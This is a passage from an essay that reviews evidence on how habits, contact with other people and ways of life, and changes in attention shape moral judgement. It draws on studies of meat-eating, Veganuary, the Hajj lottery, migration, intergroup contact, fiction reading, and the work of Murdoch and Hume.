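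So the effect is probably real but fairly small. When something reminds meat-eaters of slaughter, they attribute slightly less mental capacity to the animal. But nobody in these studies had to eat anything, and all the participants already ate meat. To find out whether years of eating meat taught them this response, researchers would at least have to compare them with vegetarians, as Jacobs and colleagues suggest.

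Jacobs and colleagues also had people rate 32 kinds of animal, from gorillas to houseflies. The animals people were more willing to eat were generally the ones they thought had less of a mind, with a correlation of −0.45. This could mean that people eat chickens because they think chickens are stupid, or that eating chickens leads people to think so. Across participants, the correlation was only −0.06, so people who thought highly of animal minds in general were hardly less willing to eat animals.

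In another study in *Don't mind meat*, participants rated an animal's mind before and after the researchers asked them to eat either gourmet beef or an apple. Expecting to eat beef lowered the ratings, and people who lowered their ratings felt less bad, as dissonance theory predicts. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this study, and Tan and colleagues found no significant link between denying animals' minds and feeling bad. Tan's team had also expected people who identify strongly with animals to deny minds more, since meat should trouble them more, but their first study found no sign of this.

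*The 'me' in meat* describes a more direct test of the idea that meat-eaters think this way to protect their image of themselves as good people. If they do, people who have just affirmed what is good about themselves should find it easier to admit that eating animals is wrong. Two early experiments suggested this was true, but a third, with 719 participants and a plan registered in advance, did not repeat the result. As with the essays, the evidence that people's opinions fit their behaviour is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

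### A month without meat

Nora's case is the opposite, because she stopped eating meat. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* (Becker, Kozmér and colleagues, 2022) reviews what happens to people who stop. In a study by Paul Rozin and colleagues, 53% of 104 vegetarians said they now avoided meat because it disgusted them, but only 14.4% said disgust had been one of their original reasons. So for most of those who felt disgust, it seems to have come after they changed their diet. However, they were recalling decisions they might have made years before, and for some vegetarians the disgust clearly came first. One gave up meat at breakfast, when a strip of undercooked bacon rind hung from their mouth.

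To track the change as it happened, Becker and colleagues surveyed meat-eaters who planned to take part in Veganuary, a campaign that asks people to eat a vegan diet for January. Of 1,125 people, 60 were suitable, and 40 completed surveys in both December and February. Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how disgusting ordinary cooked meat looked in pictures.

Only 11 of the 40 went the whole month without meat, so the researchers revised their hypotheses and compared people who had cut down a lot with people who had cut down a little. The more people had cut down, the more their disgust at meat had grown. The correlation between change in meat intake and change in disgust was −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.66 to −0.15). A reaction-time test meant to measure automatic associations with meat showed no such link.

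Becker and colleagues' design cannot establish their conclusion that eating less meat had a powerful effect on disgust. They measured disgust only before and after, so the same correlation would appear if people went off meat in the second week for some other reason and ate less of it as a result. One participant, for example, had seen a video in which a piece of meat contracted when somebody cut it. Disgust in December did not predict how much meat people ate in January once the researchers allowed for how much they usually ate. That is weak evidence against this explanation, because a study of 40 people could easily have missed a modest effect.

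These participants had also volunteered to give up meat. Their disgust ratings averaged 45 at the start, against 25 in an earlier sample of 605 meat-eaters. Piazza and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people either to pledge 28 days without meat or to make no pledge. Becker and colleagues report that the people who pledged had more cravings for meat than the others. Cravings were less likely among those who had thought from the start that eating meat was wrong in some way. Abstaining may therefore turn people further against meat if they already leaned that way, and make others crave it more. Nora was only trying to save money, so she might have spent the month craving meat.

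Two later studies at the University of Exeter found that many people liked meat less after taking part in Veganuary and thought of themselves less as meat-eaters, according to Public Sector Catering's *Research finds Veganuary ‘transforms’ attitudes to meat consumption* (2025). This is what Bem would expect. But according to the campaign's own website, Veganuary, participants are probably more ready than most people to change their diet, which could account for part of the shift. *Does taking part in Veganuary put people off meat* (Lawrence, Becker and Hearn, 2025) describes a new study that surveys people before the month, after it and three months later, which should better show which changes last.

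Being disgusted by meat is also different from thinking it wrong to eat, since someone could feel the disgust without objecting to other people eating meat. Neuroscience News reports a study of 252 people who reject meat, whose response to roast chicken or steak resembled meat-eaters' response to the idea of eating dog or human flesh. Becker and colleagues favour a non-moral explanation. They suggest that humans evolved a disgust response to all meat because it can carry disease, that people suppress this response for the kinds they regularly eat, and that it returns when they stop eating meat.

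Rozin thought that the change goes further for some vegetarians, who begin to condemn a practice they once treated as a matter of taste. This is called *moralisation*, and he thought disgust was part of how it happens. Disgust at meat is more common among people who gave it up for moral reasons than among those who did so for their health, which fits his view. It would also fit the view that disgust and moral objections both come before people give up meat.

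Feinberg and colleagues (2019) found that people can moralise meat without giving it up. They followed meat-eaters over time, some through a university course that dealt with animal suffering and others through a short series of videos. Those who came to see meat as a moral issue tended to have felt emotions such as disgust and guilt, or to have connected the subject with principles they already held. These feelings and arguments came before any change in diet. Habits may still affect moral views, but we cannot assume that a vegetarian holds hers simply because she stopped eating meat.

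### Getting used to lying and killing

Aristotle says that the same activities produce both good and bad character, just as playing the lyre produces both good and bad players. In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues studied how dishonesty grows with repetition. Participants looked at a picture of a jar of pennies and advised a partner with a worse view how much money it held. When exaggerating would earn them money at the partner's expense, their lies started small and grew during the session. Scans of some participants' brains showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less as they continued to lie. A sharper drop in its response predicted a bigger increase in the next lie.

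We cannot tell from the scans whether their guilt was wearing off, because the amygdala also responds to things that are merely new or important. The increase in lying doesn't imply a more lenient view of lying either, since a person can cheat more and more while thinking it just as wrong as before. The experiment is good evidence that lying escalated in one laboratory game with small stakes, but weaker evidence about moral judgement.

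In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, which consisted largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942, they shot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander had offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted at once. Many of the others came back shaken and drank heavily that night. Browning argues that the killing then became routine, and that men who had been sick at Józefów could later joke about it. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 people.

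Browning attributes the policemen's behaviour to conformity and obedience as well as habit. After Józefów, the officers gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries and used the policemen to clear ghettos and guard trains, so the men often had less to get used to. Browning's evidence comes mainly from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had good reason to say that they had been horrified at first. Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same testimony to argue that antisemitism had made them willing from the start. If he was right, habit changed the men much less than Browning's account suggests.

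Acting against one's values can also have the opposite effect. Mudde and colleagues interviewed 12 Dutch veterans with *moral injury*, a lasting struggle that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. The men, aged 41 to 63, had served in places such as Bosnia and Afghanistan. Years later they were still asking what a good life was and whether the military had acted rightly. The researchers recruited veterans with this condition, so the interviews don't measure how common it is, but these men had plainly not gone numb. Mudde and colleagues see their struggles as the kind of conflict that Dewey thought starts moral learning. Dewey thought this learning also needs a response from another person, which the veterans got from military chaplains.

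### What a habit can justify

If practice can make lying easy and dull people's reactions to screams from a lorry, a judgement doesn't seem more trustworthy because it comes from long practice. Sauer tells a story about a Greek princess who married the Doge of Venice in the eleventh century and ate with a small golden fork. The Venetians were outraged, and when she died young they took it as divine punishment. A lifetime of eating without forks had taught them only that forks weren't the custom in Venice.

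We can't tell whether practice has improved a person's moral judgement by asking whether it sharpened or dulled their feelings. A medical student who feels faint at her first operation will get used to cutting people open, and nobody thinks that this corrupts her view of surgery. The Venetians had strong feelings about cutlery, but that didn't make their judgement of it sound.

Practice does sometimes supply evidence. Before her month without meat, Nora could only guess how much she would miss it, and anyone who defends eating meat because life without it would be miserable relies on the same kind of guess. After the month she knows this fact about herself, but it bears only on that argument, not on how much a pig's suffering matters.

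Aristotle accepts much of the objection. He says people need a teacher because they can become bad builders by building badly, and he thinks the habits they form in youth make "all the difference". He also thinks good habits are not enough. A well-brought-up person does not need the reasons for her judgements "at the start", which implies that she should come to understand them later. On this view, a habit deserves trust when a person learned it from good models and can eventually see why those models were right.

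Good models are hard to identify. A man with bad habits will tend to admire the wrong people and find their reasons convincing. The workmate had a teacher too, perhaps an older man who showed him how to load pigs quickly and ignore the noise. The Venetians had learned their manners from respectable parents. Dewey complained that Aristotle trusted the good man's perceptions without allowing for how far local custom determines who counts as good. Later reflection may not help much if people's upbringing gives them their starting points.

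Aristotle allows that people who lack the right starting points can still learn from others. He quotes the poet Hesiod, who says that the best man works everything out for himself, a good man listens to sound advice, and only a man who can do neither is useless. The workmate could therefore improve by listening to somebody with better habits, though he would first have to meet such a person and take her seriously.

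## Wider experience of other people and other ways of life

People often meet someone with different habits by chance. Suppose Nora needs help with the rent and takes in a lodger, Meera, who is from Gujarat and whose family has eaten no meat for generations. Meera never argues about meat, but after a year of sharing a kitchen with her, Nora may think differently about eating it.

### What a lodger could change

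Nora might simply learn some facts. Suppose she thinks eating meat is permissible because people need it to stay healthy. Meera's grandmother, a vegetarian who at ninety-one still climbs onto the roof to dry chillies, is evidence against that. But Nora could have read about healthy old vegetarians in a book, and she could tell others about them in a letter.

She would also see that another way of living works. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that societies need "experiments of living" because people find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. Nora knows what a month without meat is like, and now she sees what Meera, who has never eaten it, cooks when she comes home tired from a night shift. Like Nora's month without meat, this answers only the objection that such a life would be miserable. It doesn't show that the life is morally right, since plenty of bad arrangements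 also work smoothly for the people who run them.

Some things are hard to learn without experiencing them. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many philosophers think that when she first sees red, she learns what seeing it is like. Someone who has never gone hungry may be in a similar position when judging a hungry man for stealing bread. They know that hunger is unpleasant but may still give it too little weight.

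Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) tested this idea with physical pain in *What Constitutes Torture?* People were more likely to classify exposure to cold as torture if they had an arm in iced water while they decided. The researchers concluded that people who are comfortable underestimate the pain. However, people who had taken their arm out ten minutes earlier judged much like people who had not felt the iced water at all. Experiencing pain may therefore change moral judgement only briefly.

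Nora might also come to like Meera. She would then wince at jokes about vegetarians that she used to laugh at, and might listen to reasons she would have ignored from a stranger. Getting to know gay people may have changed attitudes toward them across whole societies in this way. But liking Meera can also make Nora take Meera's side when Meera is wrong.

Most experiments on wider experience measure what participants think of a group, and only a few measure which acts participants think are wrong. The two can differ, since someone can like Meera without agreeing with her about meat.

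### Pilgrims chosen by lottery

People who travel usually already differ from people who stay at home, so comparing the two groups shows little about the effects of travel. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) avoids this problem by comparing winners and losers of the lottery Pakistan uses to allocate most of its visas for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. Nearly 135,000 people entered the draw for the January 2006 pilgrimage, and 59% won. The researchers interviewed 1,605 applicants in Punjab province five to eight months after the pilgrimage.

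Almost all the winners went (99%), but so did 11% of the losers, who found a place some other way. A plain comparison of winners and losers would therefore understate the effect of going. The researchers corrected for this, in essence, by dividing:

effect of going = (average for winners − average for losers) / (0.99 − 0.11)

If winners of the draw score 0.11 standard deviations higher than losers on some scale, the estimated effect of making the journey is about 0.13 standard deviations. This estimate applies to people who would go if they won the draw but not if they lost.

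Most of the pilgrims spent about 40 days in Mecca and Medina, and the Hajj brings together more than two million people from over a hundred countries. Going on the Hajj improved their views of people from other countries by 0.15 standard deviations. The largest gain, 0.32, was for Indonesians, whom the pilgrims had noticed more than any other foreigners except Saudis. One older woman remembered an Indonesian who gave her Vicks VapoRub when she had flu.

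The pilgrims also became more likely to say that different ethnic groups, Muslim sects and religions are equal. The biggest shift concerned other religions, whose followers they could not have met in Mecca because non-Muslims are not allowed to attend the pilgrimage. Their opinion of Europeans stayed the same.

Some of the questions were about moral judgements. Pilgrims were 17% more likely to say that it is never right to physically punish someone who has dishonoured the family. The share who called Osama bin Laden's goals incorrect rose from 6.8% to 13.1%. Pilgrims were also more supportive of girls' education and women's professional work, but they were no more willing to question inheritance rules that favour men or to accept that a woman may divorce her husband.

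This pattern fits what the pilgrims had seen. Women in Pakistan rarely go to the mosque, but in Mecca they pray beside men. Nothing about the Hajj casts doubt on Islamic inheritance law. Clingingsmith and colleagues suggest that pilgrims may move towards the average view of the people around them. If so, someone from a more liberal country might come home more conservative, and whether the journey improves a person's judgement would depend partly on the views she started with.

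The researchers think the effects came mostly from exposure to other Muslims. Pilgrims had gained no formal religious knowledge, their social position at home had hardly changed, and some of the effects were larger for those who travelled in small parties and so mixed more. But the Hajj is a physically hard religious ritual, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of the ritual from those of mixing with other pilgrims. Returned pilgrims also have religious standing, which may have made some of them readier to voice tolerant opinions they already held.

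### Waiters in the Gulf

A year or two abroad might change people more than 40 days would. In *Bridging the Gulf*, Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth (2022) recruited 392 people in Mizoram, a remote and mostly Christian state in north-east India, who wanted to work overseas. They chose half at random to receive five weeks of hospitality training and interviews with hotels and restaurants in the Persian Gulf. Over the next two years, 23% of this half moved abroad, compared with 3% of the others.

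At the end, the half with access to jobs scored over a third of a standard deviation higher on a scale of tolerance towards other ethnic, cultural and national groups. Their migration rate was only 20 percentage points higher than the other half's, so the same kind of division as in the Hajj study gives an effect of 1.79 standard deviations for those who went. The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size, which is hard to believe. Dividing by 0.2 makes any error five times as large, only about 45 people in the half with access to jobs had moved, and 37% of all participants did not answer the final survey.

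The researchers also surveyed the migrants' close relatives at home, who had gained a good deal from the money the migrants sent but had become no more tolerant. This makes money an unlikely explanation. The comparison is also a rough real-life version of the test of writing to a friend who stayed behind. The relatives presumably heard about the Filipino flatmate and the Bangladeshi cook, but this did not make them more tolerant.

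The migrants' views did not all move in one direction. They were nearly twice as likely as the others to call themselves citizens of the world, but no more willing to have other Indians move to Mizoram. *How Migrating Overseas Shapes Political Preferences*, a second paper on the trial by Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth, argues that migration also made people more conservative about taxing and spending. A socialist who welcomed the tolerance as a product of wider experience would have to explain why the same experience doesn't count in favour of lower taxes.

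### Christians and Muslims on one team

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice between groups when they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of people in authority. The migrants, who waited on tables in Qatar, hardly met their customers and employers as equals, yet their opinions improved most towards Middle Easterners, who were often those customers or employers.

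Playing football together comes much closer to the contact Allport had in mind. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) organised two-month leagues for Christian amateur players who had fled the Islamic State. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit in its attacks. Every team received three extra players, and Mousa decided at random whether these were Muslims or fellow Christians.

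Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week. Some of that difference came from old teammates staying together, but 15% of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from elsewhere.

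Mousa found hardly any change away from the pitch. She gave every player an eight-dollar voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use it or to come to a mixed dinner, and they were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours. They agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, but they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before.

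### What the reviews of contact find

Psychologists for years treated the contact hypothesis as more or less settled. In *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006), Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies and concluded that contact with members of a group typically reduces prejudice towards the whole group. But only about 5% of their evidence was experimental, according to FORRT's *Intergroup Contact Theory*. Most of the studies measured contact people already had, and people who already have little prejudice are more likely to make friends across group lines.

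Later reviews covered only experiments. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) found 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results after a delay. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) covered 41 experiments for which researchers had registered their main measures in advance, so that they couldn't pick the most favourable result afterwards. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) combined 61 experiments on face-to-face contact, registered or not.

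| Review | Evidence | Average effect (standard deviations) | Registered experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* | 515 studies, mostly observational | 0.43 | not reported |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 experiments | 0.39 | 0.02 (three experiments) |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Clochard | 61 experiments | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The average shrinks when researchers have less freedom to choose what they report. Lowe's average of 0.08 standard deviations would move the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Part of the gap between his figure and Clochard's comes from differences in which results they counted. When Lowe applied his own rules to 13 experiments from an earlier review by Clochard, he got an average of 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12. The true average for a well-run programme is probably around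 0.1, and individual programmes differ widely.

Better conditions for contact between groups do not reliably produce larger effects. Lowe's review found no larger effects in experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions, and Clochard found smaller effects where people shared a goal more fully. The Norwegian army had recruits from different ethnic backgrounds share rooms during eight weeks of boot camp, a setting with about as much cooperation among equals as is practical. Recruits who had lived with members of ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

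Clochard found that contact improved opinions of the whole group as well as of the individuals people had met. Lowe found that, within the same experiment, effects on views of the whole group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on views of those individuals, though this comparison uses at most a dozen experiments. The two findings are compatible, because contact can improve views of the whole group by a smaller amount. If Nora comes to admire Meera, she may think slightly better of vegetarians in general, or she may decide that Meera is an exception.

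Contact can also change attitudes and behaviour in opposite directions. Lowe describes an experiment in which Lebanese and Syrian teenagers took a 12-week support course in mixed or separate classes. Two weeks later, those from the mixed classes expressed less prejudice than those from the separate classes, which on its own would have suggested that the course was a success. But they were also five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture, perhaps because they felt they had already mixed enough that summer.

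### Fathers of daughters

Parents are much closer to their children than teammates are to each other, and they cannot usually choose a child's sex. Among politicians with the same number of children, the number of daughters is therefore close to random. The comparison has to hold family size fixed because parents who want a boy may keep having children after several girls.

Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, used the fact that a child's sex is largely a matter of chance to study members of the United States Congress. She found that each additional daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. Politicians with daughters might know more about the risks women face, or just care more about them. Either way, the finding suggested that family life could influence votes even on issues where members had already heard the arguments many times.

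Washington's finding about daughters has not held up well. Costa and colleagues (2019) found that in later congresses, after allowing for party, having a daughter predicted neither men's votes on women's issues nor the bills they sponsored. They suggested that growing party loyalty might have crowded out the influence of family. If so, daughters should have mattered at least as much in earlier decades, when party lines were looser. Another team reproduced Washington's result for the four congresses she studied but found no such effect in the eight before or the eight after, so her result looks like a fluke of one group of politicians.

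Judges are less bound by party discipline than members of Congress. In *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, Glynn and Sen (2015) found that federal appeal judges with daughters voted in a more feminist direction on gender issues than those with only sons. According to the legal news site Above the Law, judges with at least one daughter did so in 7% more cases, and judges with one daughter did so in 16% more cases than judges with one son. Judges appointed by Republicans accounted for most of the difference. This may be a real effect among people who are freer to vote as they choose, but given what happened to the congressional finding, the study needs repeating on other judges.

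Even if the effect is real, it is unclear how having a daughter produces it. A sixty-year-old judge has known women all his life and has presumably had many chances to learn what their lives are like, so a daughter may have changed his concern for women more than his knowledge of them.

### Wiser or more lenient?

Contact studies mostly test whether people become kinder to an outsider. Wider experience might also change how strictly people judge everyone. Jiao, Yang and Xu (2025), in *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong*, distinguished exposure to other cultures, such as watching foreign films, from interaction, such as talking to foreigners and sharing feelings with them. In a survey of 139 people in China, those with more interaction judged acts such as cheating in a test and tax fraud less harshly (a correlation of −0.23), but those with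 more exposure did not.

In a follow-up experiment, people wrote about a memorable interaction with a foreigner, a memorable foreign film or book, or a trip to the shops, and then judged four offences, including theft and a fraudulent CV. Those who wrote about a foreigner rated the offences less unacceptable than the other two groups did, averaging 4.08 on a seven-point scale, against 4.56 for the shopping group. They also wanted less punishment than the shopping group did, but thought the offences just as wrong. In a further experiment with 157 people, writing about a foreigner had no overall effect, although it made people more lenient if they already believed that rules should depend on circumstances.

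The experiments are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. All participants in the first experiment had some experience of other cultures, and the researchers changed only what participants had just been thinking about. This is more like Haidt's use of hypnosis than a change in vantage point. A separate study tested 43 students before and after two weeks abroad and reports that they became more lenient, but it had no comparison group, and the paper gives the same average, 8.03, before and after the trip.

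Living among foreigners may make people more lenient, and a story told by the historian Herodotus helps to show when that would be wise. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' bodies. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who ate their dead fathers, what payment they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to say such things. A listener might conclude that any custom is acceptable, but she could just as well notice that both peoples were trying to honour their fathers, and become more lenient about funerals while staying strict about neglecting one's parents.

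On this view, wise leniency should be selective. Learning about other customs gives a person reason to relax about customs, but no obvious reason to mind less when someone fakes a CV. The participants in the experiment became more lenient about exactly that sort of offence, which looks more like laxity, though they did not think it any less wrong. They may have punished less because they better understood why people do bad things, or because they were indifferent, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

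Experience of other countries may also make people less honest. *The Dark Side of Going Abroad* (2017), by Jackson Lu and colleagues, reports eight studies with more than 2,200 people. In one, French school students could lie about having solved an unsolvable anagram. About 30% lied before they went abroad, and nearly half did after six months away. They were also six months older, so the comparison doesn't prove much by itself. In other studies, people who had been to more countries cheated more and were more inclined to think morality is relative. The number of countries mattered more than the time spent in them. Perhaps people who visit many countries see many sets of rules broken but don't stay long enough to learn what the rules are for.

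By contrast, pilgrims in the Hajj study fasted more often and became stricter about violence in the name of family honour, although they moved away from local customs such as wearing amulets. Seeing other ways of life had not made them lenient in general. Unlike most people on a gap year, they had also spent their time among people who shared a demanding moral code and were doing their best to follow it.

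### Stories at the door

Getting to know people takes time, so campaigners have tried to get similar results from a conversation. In 2014 *Science* published a study that appeared to show that a short talk with a gay canvasser could change a voter's mind about same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to build on the study and found signs that the data were not genuine. They and a colleague exposed the problem, and the journal retracted the paper.

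Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment in Miami. Canvassers visited voters and talked with them for about ten minutes about either recycling or transgender people. When the topic was transgender people, the canvassers asked voters to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) reports that, in this study of 501 voters, these conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months.

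Their later paper, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), comes closer to separating the effect of stories from the effect of arguments. It covers three experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers gave only arguments for including unauthorised immigrants, while others gave the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories with the voter without passing judgement. Arguments alone had no effect. Adding the stories improved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least four months.

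The effect is small, but the conversation took only ten minutes, and the effect matches Lowe's average for contact experiments that often took much longer. It is less clear what the story adds, because a voter who hears how a neighbour fears deportation both learns something about the neighbour and has a friendly conversation with a stranger who doesn't tell her off. In later experiments, Kalla and Broockman found the most reliable results when people heard about someone else's experience, and less evidence that voters needed to tell their own stories.

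Hearing about hardship may do little to move a listener who sees nothing of herself in the sufferer. *In Their Shoes* (2025) reports experiments in which background information about a person made people more helpful towards them only when it made the person easier to relate to. An earlier version (2024) also reports that Americans in counties where they are more likely to have met people from a particular country feel more similar to those people and give more after a disaster there. This would explain why Nora might respond more to one story about Meera's night shifts than to a pamphlet on Indian farming. It also means that Nora would find it harder to sympathise with a pig than with a nurse, because a pig is less like her.

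### Stories in books

Novels introduce readers to more lives than they could encounter in person, and many people believe that reading them makes us better. The best-known evidence came from David Kidd and Emanuele Castano, who reported in 2013 that people who had just read a few pages of literary fiction were better at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) could not replicate this result with 792 participants, and neither could a large project that re-ran 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. When David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) pooled 14 experiments, they found that fiction improved people's understanding of others by about 0.15 standard deviations. However, someone can recognise other people's emotions accurately without caring about them, as a good confidence trickster does.

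A study of attitudes to animals tests moral concern more directly. *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare* (Małecki, Pawłowski and Sorokowski, 2016) reports an experiment with 921 people in Poland. Those who read an extract from a novel about an animal suffering abuse showed more concern for animal welfare afterwards than those who read something unrelated. It made no difference whether the story was presented as true or invented, so it cannot have worked mainly as evidence of what happens to animals. It may have reminded readers of something they already believed. The researchers measured attitudes straight afterwards, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

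Gasser, Frei and colleagues (2026) tested fiction over a much longer period in *Promoting intergroup inclusion through literary discussions in fourth and fifth grades*. They assigned 41 Swiss primary classes, with 744 children, either to normal language lessons or to a year of reading and discussing three or four novels about exclusion and standing up for others. The children ran the discussions in small groups, and the teachers mostly stayed out of them.

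By June, the children who had read the novels were somewhat keener to play with an imagined newcomer from abroad (0.19 standard deviations). Among children without a migration background, sympathy for such a newcomer rose by 0.22. Fourth-graders also became more confident that their classmates would help a child who was left out (0.58, the largest effect). But Gasser and colleagues also asked the children which of their actual classmates they liked and disliked, and on that measure the programme made no overall difference between children with and without a migration background.

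It is easier to imagine being kind than to be kind, so this is a serious gap. The researchers point out that the novels they used often dealt with exclusion in general, and that programmes with a more explicit message may get bigger effects partly because children learn which answer the adults want. The study had no follow-up, and the comparison classes received no special attention, so some of the benefit may have come from having enthusiastic researchers around.

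Discussion might matter more than the story if it gets children to reason about fairness. In *Developing inclusive youth*, 528 American children worked through eight stories about children leaving someone out (Yee, Luken Raz and colleagues, 2025). Those who more often explained their answers by fairness or other people's feelings also judged exclusion more harshly in a later test and showed more empathy for children of several races. However, this analysis compared children within the programme, so it cannot show that reasoning changed them, because children who already hated seeing others left out would naturally choose "it's unfair" from a list of reasons.

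### Hostile meetings and chosen company

Experience can also make people's views worse. In an experiment near Boston, the political scientist Ryan Enos (2014) arranged for pairs of Spanish speakers to wait on the same railway platforms every day. After a few days, the commuters there, who were mostly white, had become more opposed to immigration. All they had learned was that more Spanish speakers were using the platform. Rivalry may have a similar effect. In a cricket league that Lowe organised in India, having teammates from other castes made men more willing to mix with other castes. Playing against them seemed to make men less willing, though too few matches were played to be sure.

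Even friendly contact sometimes backfires. Lowe reports that at one youth camp, Hindu boys in more evenly mixed teams ended up less willing to play with a Muslim stranger than Hindu boys whose teams had fewer Muslims. He estimates that about a quarter of future contact programmes would have a negative effect. Clochard found few clear cases of backlash, perhaps because small harms are as hard to detect as small benefits.

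All these experiments also study people who were willing to have the experience. The pilgrims had typically saved for more than four years, and the job-seekers from Mizoram wanted to leave. Mousa told her footballers that the league was meant to build community and that their new teammates might not be Christians. She also kept Muslims to about a quarter of each team and chose only Muslims who, like the Christians, had been displaced by the Islamic State. Christians who were unwilling to play with Muslims could stay at home, and we know much less about how a season in a mixed team would affect them.

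Outside experiments, people choose each other's company even more freely. Nora's advertisement for the room said that the lodger must not mind the smell of bacon. Meera, a vegetarian, laughed and rang the number. A stricter vegetarian, who might have told Nora exactly what she thought of the pig farm, read the same advertisement and didn't reply.

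## Changes in attention and emotional response

People can also change their minds about someone they have known for years. In a 1962 essay, the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch imagined a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, rude and childish, though she never shows it. Murdoch supposes that D has since moved away or died, so M can no longer treat her any better or worse. M then admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous, and reconsiders her memories of D. D gradually comes to seem "not undignified but spontaneous", and youthful rather than childish.

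### Looking again

Murdoch argued that much of what matters morally happens before a person chooses what to do. A person acts on how she sees a situation, which depends on how she attends to it. Sometimes she sees it so clearly that she has nothing left to decide. Murdoch was arguing against a view, held by many British philosophers in the 1950s, that everyone faces the same facts and morality is about choosing what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* illustrates this view with the work of R. M. Hare.

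Suppose D once came to lunch with wet hair, interrupted her father-in-law twice and did all the washing-up. M can't dwell on everything, and because she is jealous, she dwells on the hair and the interruptions. She then calls D "brusque", which both describes and criticises her. Philosophers call such words *thick concepts*. When M later asks herself whether D is good enough for her son, she has forgotten the washing-up, and by calling D "brusque" she has already come close to deciding that D isn't.

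Something similar happens to Nora when Owen, a new man at the pig farm, keeps holding up the loading. She thinks he is lazy until she notices that he stops whenever a lame pig falls behind. But Nora has learned a fact, which she could put in a letter to her friend at home. M's case is stranger because she already had all her facts. In a letter, she would describe the same lunch in kinder words, and the friend would have no way to tell whether the old description or the new one was right.

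M might not know either whether her new view of D is accurate. Perhaps she has merely got tired of disliking D, or enjoys thinking of herself as tolerant. Murdoch stipulates that the new view is accurate, but she accepts that it need not have been. She thought the main obstacle to seeing other people was fantasy, the false picture of them that suits one's own ego. M can therefore check whether each opinion suits her ego. The old one suited her jealousy, while the new one requires her to admit that she was unfair. This test is incomplete, because a woman who keeps finding kinder words for a violent husband is also worse off for her opinion, and she is wrong about him. According to the philosopher Susan Wolf, a person can attend lovingly to someone while fully recognising his faults, so looking again should sometimes make a judgement harsher.

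### Sympathy and its correction

M had to correct a feeling before she could judge D fairly. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith thought that moral judgement in general works this way. *The Affective Foundations of Moral Cognition and Justification* (Rothstein, 2011) summarises Hume's view that reason helps people categorise a situation, but their feelings determine how they assess it. These feelings come largely from sympathy, by which Hume meant sharing the pleasure or pain that a person's character brings to those around him.

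People feel more sympathy for those close to them. Hume observed that a loyal servant may move his master more than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, though the master doesn't conclude that the servant is more admirable. The master allows for the distance, as people do when they judge the size of someone far away. Hume admitted that feelings often fail to follow this correction, so a person may sincerely say that two famines are equally bad and still cry only over the nearer one.

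Smith thought that people approve of someone's feeling when they imagine themselves in that person's place and find that they would share it. He also saw how weak this sympathy can be. A man in Europe who knew he would lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake all night, but he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save his finger. Smith thought this was because the man had learned to look at himself as an impartial spectator would.

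Immanuel Kant denied that such feelings can justify a moral judgement. He thought they vary too much in strength from person to person to provide a common standard of right and wrong. His modern supporters can add that people get disgusted, angry or sentimental for reasons unrelated to the act they are judging.

Hume could accept that last point, since it explains why sympathy needs correcting. He and Kant disagree about what would remain if the feeling were gone. Some experiments bear on this disagreement more than others. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* points out that the claim that emotion makes something seem wrong in the first place is much stronger than the claim that it slightly influences an existing opinion. Experiments on passing moods mostly test the weaker claim.

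### Foul smells and bitter drinks

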